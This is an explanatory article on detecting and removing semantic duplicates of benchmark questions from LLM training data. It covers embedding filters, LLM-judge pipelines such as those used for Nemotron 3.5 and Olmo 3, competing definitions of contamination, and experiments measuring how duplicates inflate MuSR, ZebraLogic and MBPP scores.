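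The high rate in SLAKE-En wasn't good evidence of copying either. Xu and colleagues examined 20 strictly flagged images by hand and found the same type of scan, taken from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one ambiguous case. Scans of the same body part look very alike, so a false-alarm rate measured on a broad collection doesn't hold for them. The method also assumes the collection contains few copies of its own. Many copies would fill the closest 1% and make the threshold stricter than intended.

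### How rare duplicates lower precision

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when duplicates are rare. Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 items contains 400 duplicates, the rate of 4 in 10,000 that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for a typical MBPP task. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 360 of the duplicates and 9,996 clean items, so about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

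| | Duplicates | Clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 9,996 | 10,356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 989,604 | 989,644 |
| Total | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 360 / 10,356, or about 3.5%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of duplicates in the data:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the filter could flag only about one clean item in 2,800, instead of one in 100.

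Test sets with many duplicates hide this problem. On Yang and colleagues' mix of 100 reworded and 100 random pairs, the filter above would flag 90 duplicates and one clean pair, for a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94. On the million training items, the same filter's F1 score is 0.07.

A developer who deletes every flagged item loses about 1% of the clean data, which may be acceptable, though 40 duplicates remain. But anyone who treats the 10,356 flags as a count of duplicates will overestimate contamination by a factor of 26.

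Figures from Weerawardhena and colleagues show the same effect in real data. They counted how many benchmark questions had an embedding match in various public training sets, then how many had a match that an LLM judge (a language model) confirmed as a real duplicate.

| Benchmark | Training set | Questions flagged by embedding | Questions confirmed by the judge | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
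| MATH | Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% | 91% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) | Primus-Reasoning | 91.5% | 74.9% | 82% |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% | 46% |
| GSM8K | Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% | 5% |
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% | 2% |
| GSM8K | OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% | 1% |

Most flags are correct for the first two training sets, whose creators disclosed that they contain questions from these benchmarks, but almost none are correct in the last three rows. Weerawardhena and colleagues say the judge checked a subset of the matches, so the confirmed shares may be too low. Even so, the same procedure gives nearly equal flag rates for MATH in Open-Platypus, where contamination is severe, and GSM8K in OpenOrca, where the judge found very little.

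### Why a low typical score isn't enough

Researchers often plot a histogram of each training item's highest similarity score to any benchmark item. The peak shows how close a typical training item is to the benchmark, but contamination comes from the few items in the right-hand tail.

Suppose a million clean items have an average score of 0.30, and a developer replaces 400 of them with close paraphrases that score 0.95. The average rises by only 0.00026. In a histogram whose tallest bar represents 100,000 items and is 10 centimetres high, a bar for all 400 paraphrases would be less than half a millimetre high, so the contaminated and clean datasets would look the same. *D-COT* cites low similarity as a sign of well-separated domains, but the peak of its similarity distribution is less informative about contamination than the tail, where 102 samples scored above 0.55 against MMLU-Pro.

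The bulk of a similarity distribution can reveal little about contamination. In Olmo 3's data, high-scoring matches were sparse, yet the closest match to an MBPP task was usually a duplicate. For MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of deduction, the highest cosine was about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read the closest matches. This is better evidence against contamination than a low average, although it still assumes that the embedding model would have given a duplicate of a long story a higher score.

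The length of the tail also depends on the size of the benchmark. A training item's score is its highest similarity to any test question, so each extra question is another chance of a high match. If each unrelated question has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, and the N questions are independent, at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is one in 100,000, a benchmark of 250 questions would flag about 2,500 of a million clean training items, and one of 12,000 questions would flag about 113,000. Real questions overlap in subject, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a threshold calibrated on a small benchmark can still flag far too many clean items on a large one.

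A larger training set also tends to produce more matches when a developer searches for the closest training item to each test question, because it offers more candidates. In the security study, 11.6% of GSM8K questions had an embedding match in Alpaca, which has about 52,000 items, and 90.6% had one in OpenOrca, which has 4.2 million. The judge confirmed less than 1% in both. The training set's subject matters too. Open-Platypus has only about 25,000 items but includes questions from MATH, and 63.5% of GSM8K questions had a match there. The judge confirmed almost none of those matches.

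## How are borderline items judged and removed?

An embedding search produces a list of suspected matches between training texts and test questions, many of which may be harmless. A developer can delete every listed text from the training data, have a language model compare each text with the question it matched, or read the pairs by hand. A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and exclude the affected questions from the score. Borderline items are the hardest to handle because they are similar enough to a test question to be suspect but aren't plainly copies, so developers also have to decide what counts as a duplicate.

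### Deleting and reading by hand

Deleting every item above the similarity threshold takes the least work. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the models and datasets behind recent language models, reports that NVIDIA filtered some Nemotron data this way. NVIDIA encoded each sample with an embedding model and removed those with high cosine similarity to problems from four coding benchmarks. The data it kept therefore depended on the embedding model.

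Automatic deletion usually removes little clean data, but it sometimes removes a lot. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, reports matching fine-tuning data against benchmarks and removing 47 of 219,223 examples from one multilingual dataset and 60,367 of 346,751 (17.4%) from another. It attributes most of the second loss to false positives, which it describes as common in multilingual data.

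Reading suspected matches is more accurate when there are few of them. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe with 9 million fine-tuning examples, an n-gram search found 26 contaminated pairs of training and test items. Reviewers then read the candidates from an embedding search and confirmed another 42. Most of the confirmed pairs involved copied or lightly reformatted AIME 2024 problems.

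The 68 pairs involved only 58 training samples, but the developers also deleted every borderline case, removing 658 samples in total. About 600 of these were therefore never confirmed as duplicates. Since all 658 make up less than 0.01% of the training set, deleting them was probably more practical than debating each one.

### The 2023 LLM decontaminator

With larger lists, a language model can do the reading. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that they call the LLM decontaminator:

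1. For each test question, an embedding search finds the k most similar training items.
2. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, receives each pair in a fixed prompt and answers "True" if the training item may be a rewording of the test question, or "False" if not.

The number of judgements depends on the size of the test, not the training set. Checking the 164 HumanEval problems against CodeAlpaca's 20,000 exercises with k = 1 takes 164 judgements, while judging every possible pair would take 3.28 million.

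Yang and colleagues' method also avoids a single similarity threshold, because it uses similarity only to choose which pairs go to the judge. They found that a threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra but makes rewordings in sociology hard to find, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions.

On the reworded MMLU questions described earlier, the decontaminator reached F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.97 in English and between 0.95 and 0.99 in Chinese. The embedding check without the judge had done slightly better on English algebra and sociology, but had almost completely failed on Chinese. However, the clean pairs in this test were random, and a judge can easily reject two unrelated questions, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would handle the florist and baker problems.

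### NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a more elaborate version of the same design. After the boilerplate removal and chunking described earlier, the pipeline gives each pair of a sample and a test question two scores:

- **Verbatim overlap** is the share of the test question's runs of 8 and 13 words that also appear in the sample.
- **Semantic overlap** is the highest cosine similarity between any chunk of the sample and any chunk of the question.

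For each test question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each score separately. A shortlisted pair goes to the judge only if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or its verbatim overlap is at least 0.5.

The 28-word baker question, for example, contains 21 runs of eight words. A web page that copies the first 18 words of the question contains 11 of these runs, a verbatim overlap of 0.52, and passes the gate. A page that copies only the first 17 words contains 10 of them, an overlap of 0.48, and would need a high semantic overlap to pass. A full paraphrase would also need a high semantic overlap, because it may share no eight-word run with the question.

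Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the training sample would give a model an unfair advantage on the test question. It receives up to 8,000 characters of each text, and the pipeline cuts the middle out of anything longer. The judge writes a sentence of reasoning, then chooses one of six labels. The examples below are invented variations on the baker question.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Contamination? |
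|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Same question, with at most minor edits | The question on a homework site | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Same specific problem in other words | The question retold from the shelter's point of view | Yes |
| Answer leakage | Solving the training problem yields the test answer | The same story, but asking for the total weight of the donated rolls at 50 grams each | Yes |
| Method leakage | Same method, with different surface details or numbers | The florist problem | Yes |
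| Style overlap | Same topic or format only | A question about the flour needed for 48 rolls | No |
| No contamination | Unrelated | A question about French grammar | No |

The judge also rates severity, meaning how important it is to remove the sample, from 0 to 4, and gives its confidence in that rating. The pipeline deletes a sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3, regardless of the confidence rating.

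The florist problem could therefore get the label "method leakage" and still stay in the training data with a severity of 2. This is a sensible way to treat borderline items, since a shared method can give away a lot or very little. But the prompt defines only the ends of the scale, "harmless to keep" and "must be removed". The line between 2 and 3 is another threshold, and its position depends on how Claude Opus 4.6 interprets the numbers.

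The judge found severe contamination in about 3% of the pairs it checked. Of the 20,671 deleted samples, 14,793 came from supervised fine-tuning and 5,878 from reinforcement learning. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of the 1,808 matched test questions. The pipeline also matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, but none of the questions in eight other benchmarks.

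Some of the deleted samples would have been very hard to find by matching text. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. In other samples, an intermediate step of the solution contained the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

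The published percentages imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 test questions, or nearly 700 billion possible pairs. If 3% of the judged pairs led to the 20,671 deletions, the judge checked around 700,000 pairs, or about one in a million of those possible. A person who spent a minute on each would need nearly six years of full-time work.

The shortlist also limits what the pipeline can find, because a duplicate that ranks too low or fails the gate never reaches the judge and stays in the data. The shortlist holds at most 24 samples per question, so if one search covered 100 rewordings of the same question, at least 76 would never reach the judge.

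### Testing the judge on altered questions

Nobody knows which items in a real training set are duplicates, so the Nemotron 3.5 developers created their own duplicates. They altered every question from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, at four strengths each. Some changes were superficial, such as typing errors or extra spaces. Others cropped the question, buried it among other questions, or deleted or reordered words. A language model also wrote paraphrases, translations and more general versions. The developers chose a different model from the judge so that the judge couldn't recognise its own writing.

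They mixed the altered questions with clean ones from another benchmark in the same field. The Terminal-Bench mix had 4,361 altered questions and 731 clean ones from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The GPQA Diamond mix had 9,702 altered questions and 12,032 clean ones from MMLU-Pro.

The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond. Semantic overlap alone, with a threshold of 0.85, found 61.2% and 47.4%, respectively. Verbatim overlap alone found about a quarter. Among translated items, the full procedure recovered 94.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks but only 79.4% of the GPQA questions. The developers suggest that GPQA was harder because its short multiple-choice questions contain less distinctive text.

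These recall figures are probably conservative because, as noted earlier, some of the altered questions no longer identified the original.

The judge wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 clean questions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 55 of 700,000 pairs. However, the developers chose clean questions that were close in subject to test questions, not ones that used the same template with new numbers. The result shows that the judge can tell apart two questions in the same field, but it is weak evidence of how often the judge wrongly flags borderline items.

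### The relations a judge must tell apart

Spiesberger and colleagues used different labels, which describe how the training problem relates to the test problem. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label pairs from their search of Olmo 3's data, then compared its labels with their own on a sample of 190 items.

Suppose the test task is "Return the most frequent word in a text, ignoring case". The table gives an invented training task for each relation, and how often the judge counted real pairs with that relation as duplicates. "Subset" and "superset" describe the test task, so in a subset pair, the test task is a special case of the training task.

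| Human label | Example of a training task | Duplicate? | Judge said duplicate: CodeForces | Judge said duplicate: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Return the most frequent word in a text. Ignore case. | Yes | 100% | 100% (one pair) |
| Equivalent | Which word occurs most often in this string? Treat "The" and "the" as the same. | Yes | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | Return the k most frequent words in a text, ignoring case. | Yes | 69.6% | 83.5% |
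| Superset | Convert a text to lowercase and split it into words. | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | Check whether two words are anagrams by counting their letters. | No | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | Reverse the order of the words in a sentence. | No | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge often confused exact and equivalent pairs, but this doesn't matter because both count as duplicates. Its serious errors were on subsets, where it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. Recognising a subset requires working out that a solution to the training problem also solves the test problem, even though the training problem requires more. This is obvious for word counts, where k can be set to 1, but it can be much less obvious for a competition problem that fills a page.

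The CodeForces figure is a rough estimate. Each group had 23 problems, so 30.4% is seven problems, and a standard 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 51%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each pair and measured how well its labels agreed, using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP. The judge is therefore fairly consistent, but it could still make the same mistake in all ten runs.

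As with similarity thresholds, even a false-alarm rate of about 5% can produce many wrong flags when most of the pairs are clean. To reduce these errors, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check every flagged pair. It received the first judge's reasoning and a warning that it might be wrong. This second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the subsets that the first judge missed because it covers only flagged pairs.

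The researchers also trained two smaller open models to imitate the judge, as a step towards filtering whole training sets with little compute. On new pairs, about 97% of the models' flags agreed with the judge's labels, and the models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces ones. The researchers scored the models against the judge's labels, so a small model's score would not drop if it missed the same subsets as Gemini.

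### Where reasonable definitions differ

Even an accurate judge needs a definition of contamination, and Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a narrower one in *IronLLM* than Spiesberger and colleagues do. They count a sample as contaminated only if it matches the test question in both its meaning and what it tests. They do not count related examples constructed independently. The team, at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, trained a small language model for robots and cars. They compared their fine-tuning data with benchmark questions, sent pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to an LLM judge, and then inspected the results by hand.

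A textbook exercise written before the benchmark existed might ask for the k most frequent words. The IronLLM definition would probably exclude it, because its author didn't adapt it from the test and it asks for something slightly different. Spiesberger and colleagues would include it, because a model that learns to solve the exercise can also solve the test task. Their definition is functional, so it depends on what the training item teaches, not on where it came from.

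There is a good case for the narrower definition. Basic programming tests cover what every programming course teaches, so a developer who deleted every exercise that solves a test problem would delete much of the material people use to learn programming. It also seems odd to call a model's knowledge of a standard algorithm contamination when the same knowledge would count as competence in a human.

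A benchmark score is supposed to predict performance on new problems, so it does not matter whether the author of a training item had seen the test. If the item contains the solution to a test question, the model has practised that solution either way. Origin is also hard to establish. A judge usually has only the two texts, with no information about who wrote them or when, so its verdict on whether one was written independently is a guess.

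The functional definition is better for measuring whether a gain reflects reasoning on unfamiliar problems, while the narrower one is more useful for deciding whether a developer has been careless with test data.

NVIDIA's prompt leaves some of this decision to the judge by asking about an "unfair advantage" and having it rate the severity. Spiesberger and colleagues use a looser standard in the prompt for their second check than in their main definition. The prompt asks only whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Duplicate counts may therefore differ between studies even if the training data are equally contaminated.

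### Scoring the clean part of the test

A developer who discovers an overlap after training would have to retrain the model to remove it. The developer can instead report the score on only the questions with no known duplicate in the training data. The IronLLM developers did this for eight benchmarks. They combined the matches from their fine-tuning data with those from an n-gram search of the pretraining data. The n-gram search also compared answers.

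The GSM8K score fell from 78.6 on the full test to 76.9 on the clean part, while the MBPP score rose from 45.0 to 47.3. The other six scores changed by one point or less. The developers conclude that contamination had a limited effect on their results.

The scores can change little even when many questions have matches. If both GSM8K scores come from the same set of answers, at least 7% of the questions must have had a match. Removing fewer couldn't lower the score by 1.7 points, even if the model had answered all the removed questions correctly. Under the same assumption, at least 5% of the MBPP questions must have had a match, and the model must have done worse on those than on the rest.

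The MBPP result also shows a weakness of the method. The matched questions may be harder or easier than the others, so the change in score may reflect difficulty as well as contamination.

Comparing gains instead of scores reduces this problem, because the scores before and after training cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports how much reinforcement learning improved a model on several benchmarks, including ChartMuseum, a set of questions about charts. The gain on ChartMuseum was 6.51 percentage points without the one question that the overlap check flagged, and 6.46 without the two questions whose charts overlapped with training charts.

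The researchers also tested their overlap check by planting 28 passages from the training data in benchmark items, and the check found a 13-gram match for every one. This is good evidence that the check finds copied text, but the test doesn't show that it would find paraphrases.

Removing every question that has a duplicate in the training data still wouldn't leave a fully clean test, because training on those duplicates can also raise scores on other questions from the same benchmark, as the next section describes.

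### The cost of removing too much or too little

Duplicates left in the training data inflate the score and can also lead to a worse model. The Nemotron 3.5 developers say they use the same benchmarks to monitor training and to choose which saved version of the model to keep. If some questions have leaked, they may choose the version that remembers the most test content over one that is better at new tasks.

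A similarity filter that removes too much deletes the clean items closest to the benchmark, which are often the ones that best teach the skill it measures. A strict filter for a mathematics benchmark, for example, mostly deletes mathematics problems. The loss of 17.4% of a dataset in *Apertus 1.5* could therefore matter more than a random loss of the same size, particularly if the deleted examples were in languages with little other training data.

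This makes a drop in the score hard to interpret when a developer removes the flagged items and retrains the model. The original score may have been inflated, or the new model may have had less relevant material to learn from. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the filter may have missed the duplicates that affected the score.

A control run can help to separate these explanations. The developer trains a third model after deleting the same number of items on the same topics, but only items the judge marked as clean. Suppose the original model scores 60%, the model without the flagged items scores 55%, and the control model scores 58%. Losing ordinary practice material would account for about two of the five points, leaving about three for the duplicates. If the judge wrongly marked some duplicates as clean, they could be among the items deleted for the control, which would make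 the effect of contamination look smaller than it is.

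## How common are semantic duplicates, and how much do they raise scores?

The effort decontamination deserves depends on how many duplicates remain in the data and how they affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found semantic duplicates of most of the programming problems they checked. They also trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark, and in the clearest case the score rose just as much on the other half. However, they did not measure how much of Olmo 3's scores came from the duplicates already in its data.

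### What the search of Olmo 3's data found

The search covered all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning first. That data consists of about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs (a better and a worse response to the same prompt) and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. The search also covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data, in which each source kept its share of the total. It excluded the data used to train the model on long documents.

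The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest matches for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for all 257 MBPP tasks. (An appendix gives the CodeForces figure as 77.5%.) Both benchmarks had duplicates at every stage of training, and easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

These results are a problem for developers who want to report a score on only the clean part of a test. MBPP has no clean part under this definition of a duplicate. The clean problems in CodeForces are harder than average, so a lower score on them wouldn't prove that duplicates had inflated the full score.

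The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. If a problem had 10 duplicates in the full data, the chance that a random 1% sample contained at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 duplicates, the chance would be about 63%. Some of the problems that appear clean may therefore have dozens of duplicates in the rest of the data.

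A narrower definition would give a lower figure. About 290 of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs were near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language. These would cover at most 62% of the benchmark, if each belonged to a different problem, and the true share is probably lower because some problems have several such pairs.

Outsiders can find the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data because its developers publish it. Most developers don't publish theirs, so the duplicates don't show that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have more duplicates, because their training sets are larger and may include text that developers deliberately rephrased on a large scale. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside those companies can check it.

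### The copied ZebraLogic puzzles

ZebraLogic is a simpler case because the duplicates are exact copies. The reinforcement-learning data contained copies of about half of the test puzzles and at least 70% of those with a grid of 4×4 or larger.

The copies' effect on the score is less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's ZebraLogic score after each stage of post-training. It was 18.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preference pairs, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better logical reasoning. They think the second increase, of 4.5 points, is probably due to the copied puzzles.

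That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. The same reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 20.4% to 32.5%, so it may have improved reasoning in general. But its scores on two broader reasoning benchmarks, BigBenchHard and AGI Eval, rose by only 1.9 and 0.4 points.

Even if the copies caused the whole 4.5-point rise on the full test, scores on the copied half would have risen by only about 9 points on average. The effect may be modest because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers instead of showing it the solutions, so the model learns little from puzzles it never solves. Comparing scores on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, before and after reinforcement learning, would give a better estimate of the copies' effect.

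### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. As a control, they also tested it on another benchmark of a similar skill.

If scores rise only on the trained half, the model has learned those questions. If they rise on both halves but not on the control, the model has learned something about the benchmark that doesn't carry over to related tests, which the researchers call shallow generalisation. If they rise on all three, the model may have gained a broader skill.

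The researchers used either exact copies or semantic duplicates, which they made differently for each benchmark:

- **MuSR.** They used its murder mysteries, in which the model has to work out which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a logic tree, an outline of the facts and the conclusions they support. The researchers wrote a new story from the same tree, changed one suspicious fact that didn't affect the answer, or changed all the facts about the innocent suspect.
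- **ZebraLogic.** They paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or substituted new categories, such as shapes for colours.
- **MBPP.** They had Claude Opus 4.5 reword each task and write several different Python solutions, which they checked by running the benchmark's tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote step-by-step reasoning for the answers used in training. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They sampled eight answers to each question.

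The table gives accuracy in percent. The control benchmarks are True Detective for MuSR, ARC Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The score without further training is the baseline for both halves.

| Benchmark | Training items | Trained half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No further training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
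| MuSR | New story, same logic tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | One suspicious fact changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates from fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates from reinforcement-learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | No further training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
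| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates from fine-tuning data | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | No further training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
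| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates from fine-tuning data | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR gives the clearest evidence of shallow generalisation. Every kind of duplicate raised the score by about 20 points on both halves, while the control's score stayed flat. The gain on the held-out half can't come from remembered answers, because the model never trained on its stories.

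The model may instead have learned how to solve MuSR's murder mysteries. All the stories come from the same kind of outline, with facts about means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns to look for these facts can do the same with any new story. Results from a shorter run fit this explanation, because the student came close to its teacher's score on the original stories. The student scored 86–87% when Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 91.6%, wrote the reasoning, and 81–83% when GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model that scored 84.0%, wrote it.

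Learning this method is an improvement, since the model gets more new MuSR stories right. But if the model has become better only at MuSR stories, its higher score doesn't show that it has become better at multi-step deduction in general, which is what MuSR is meant to measure.

### Why ZebraLogic and MBPP gave different results

On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 on the held-out half, but semantic duplicates helped little. Paraphrasing alone added 2.3 points on the trained half and none on the held-out half. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changes together made the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too different from the test to help.

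Alternatively, the model may have had little left to learn from puzzles of this kind. About half of the test was already in its reinforcement-learning data, and Ettinger and colleagues list 159,882 logic-puzzle prompts in the fine-tuning data. Because of those earlier copies, the "held-out" half also wasn't fully held out. ZebraLogic is therefore a poor benchmark for measuring how a first exposure to duplicates affects this model.

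On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the trained half and only 2.4 on the held-out half, which looks more like memorisation than generalisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on the trained half and 7.2 on the held-out half. They also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The HumanEval gain was larger than the gain on MBPP itself, so it doesn't fit the definition of shallow generalisation. The training material may explain this. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to make each solution structurally different from the previous ones and to put an explanatory comment above every line of code. Training on several such solutions to each of 210 basic exercises probably teaches a model programming skills that also apply outside MBPP.

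HumanEval may also be too similar to MBPP to be a good control. Both ask for short Python functions, so a duplicate of an MBPP task could help with a HumanEval problem that needs the same algorithm. Chance may also explain some of the gains. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the 11.7-point gain is about twice its standard error, and the 7.2-point gain on held-out MBPP tasks is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

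Whatever the cause, the MBPP result makes it harder to treat semantic duplicates purely as leaked test content. A duplicate in the training data can teach a useful skill and also make the benchmark less informative.

### Similar items that aren't duplicates

The rows for similar non-duplicates are the most relevant to anyone setting up a similarity filter. For these rows, the researchers trained the model on items from Olmo 3's own data that had high cosine similarity to the benchmark. If closeness in embedding space were enough to inflate a score, training on these items should have raised it.

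Accuracy changed by less than 3 points on MuSR and rose by 2.4 points on MBPP, which is within the margin of error. On ZebraLogic, it fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. These results support using an embedding search only to find candidates and having a judge decide which to remove, because deleting everything above a similarity threshold also removes items that don't inflate the score.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because the model had already trained on this data and may have learned most of what it could from the items before the experiment began. The same items might have raised the score of a model that had never seen them, so the test can't show how much a developer loses by deleting them.

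Prior training could also account for the drop on ZebraLogic. The similar items came from the supervised fine-tuning data, and the model scored only 18.0% on ZebraLogic at the end of that stage. Training on that data again may have undone some of the progress from later stages. The items may also have been too easy, since most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were much simpler puzzles.

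On MuSR, even the most similar items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so that result is weak evidence about items at the thresholds developers use. A stronger test would use a model that hadn't seen any of the data and compare duplicates with non-duplicates that have the same similarity scores and solutions from the same teacher.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A training set made up entirely of test duplicates exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a more realistic proportion. They based it on their MBPP results. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP task, about 40% of the sampled texts were duplicates. Multiplying the two gives the estimated rate for a single task:

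0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

This assumes that there are no duplicates outside the closest 0.1%. The judge also missed some, and the researchers therefore call the estimate conservative.

However, the rate of 4 in 10,000 is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. The paper compares each task with about 350 million texts, so that rate implies about 140,000 duplicates per task, but an appendix reports only tens to one hundred per MBPP task in the entire dataset. The lower figure may count only the matches that the judge inspected. If it is the true total, the rate is less than one in a million, and the experiment used far too many duplicates.

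The experiment used MuSR because the researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data and so could control the model's exposure to them. They replaced 500 of 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 murder mysteries. This matched the estimated rate of 4 in 10,000 for each mystery, but the duplicates together made up 5% of the training set. A second training set had 500 exact copies instead, and a third had only clean examples.

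The researchers trained three base models on each version for ten epochs (passes through the data) and sampled 20 answers per question. The table gives accuracy in percent after the tenth epoch.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Trained | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Held-out | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
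| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Held-out | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Trained | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Held-out | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On the held-out half, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than those trained on clean data. All three differences are statistically significant.

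The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. After five epochs, the model trained with duplicates had no advantage on the held-out half, scoring 56.5% against the clean model's 57.4%. By the tenth epoch, the clean model had fallen to 51.0%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. This 6.4-point drop accounts for about half of the change in the gap between the models. Measured against the clean model's score at epoch five, the other model's advantage at epoch ten would be only 5 points.

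The Qwen results don't have this problem, because both clean models improved during training and still finished well behind. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap on the held-out half was already 12.6 points after five epochs.

After training on exact copies, the Qwen models learned the copied stories almost perfectly and also improved on the held-out ones, while Olmo 3 improved only on the copied stories. By contrast, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, and found that scores rose because of memorisation, not generalisation. Those models were much smaller, and the copies were part of pretraining instead of a short final stage, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

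### Weak controls and artificial duplicates

The claim that the gains are shallow depends on the control benchmarks, which are the weakest part of the design. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so that test may be too hard to show a modest improvement in deduction. ARC Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids.

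After training on the MuSR duplicates at the realistic rate, Qwen3-8B scored modestly higher on True Detective, so some of the gain may carry over in a more capable model. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged score on a control benchmark is only weak evidence, and recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance.

There is better evidence that duplicates raise scores on held-out items, but it comes mostly from the long detective stories in MuSR. A duplication rate estimated from short Python tasks may not apply to these stories, especially since the search found no natural duplicates of them. Each item appears in the experiment at a realistic frequency, but MuSR is an unrealistic example of a heavily duplicated benchmark.

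The artificial duplicates may also raise scores more than natural ones would. The researchers designed them to preserve the reasoning behind each answer, whereas natural duplicates often share only an algorithm with the test item. A web page containing a similar problem may have a poor solution or none. In the realistic-rate experiment, the models also trained on the same duplicates ten times, while pretraining usually uses most text only once or a few times.

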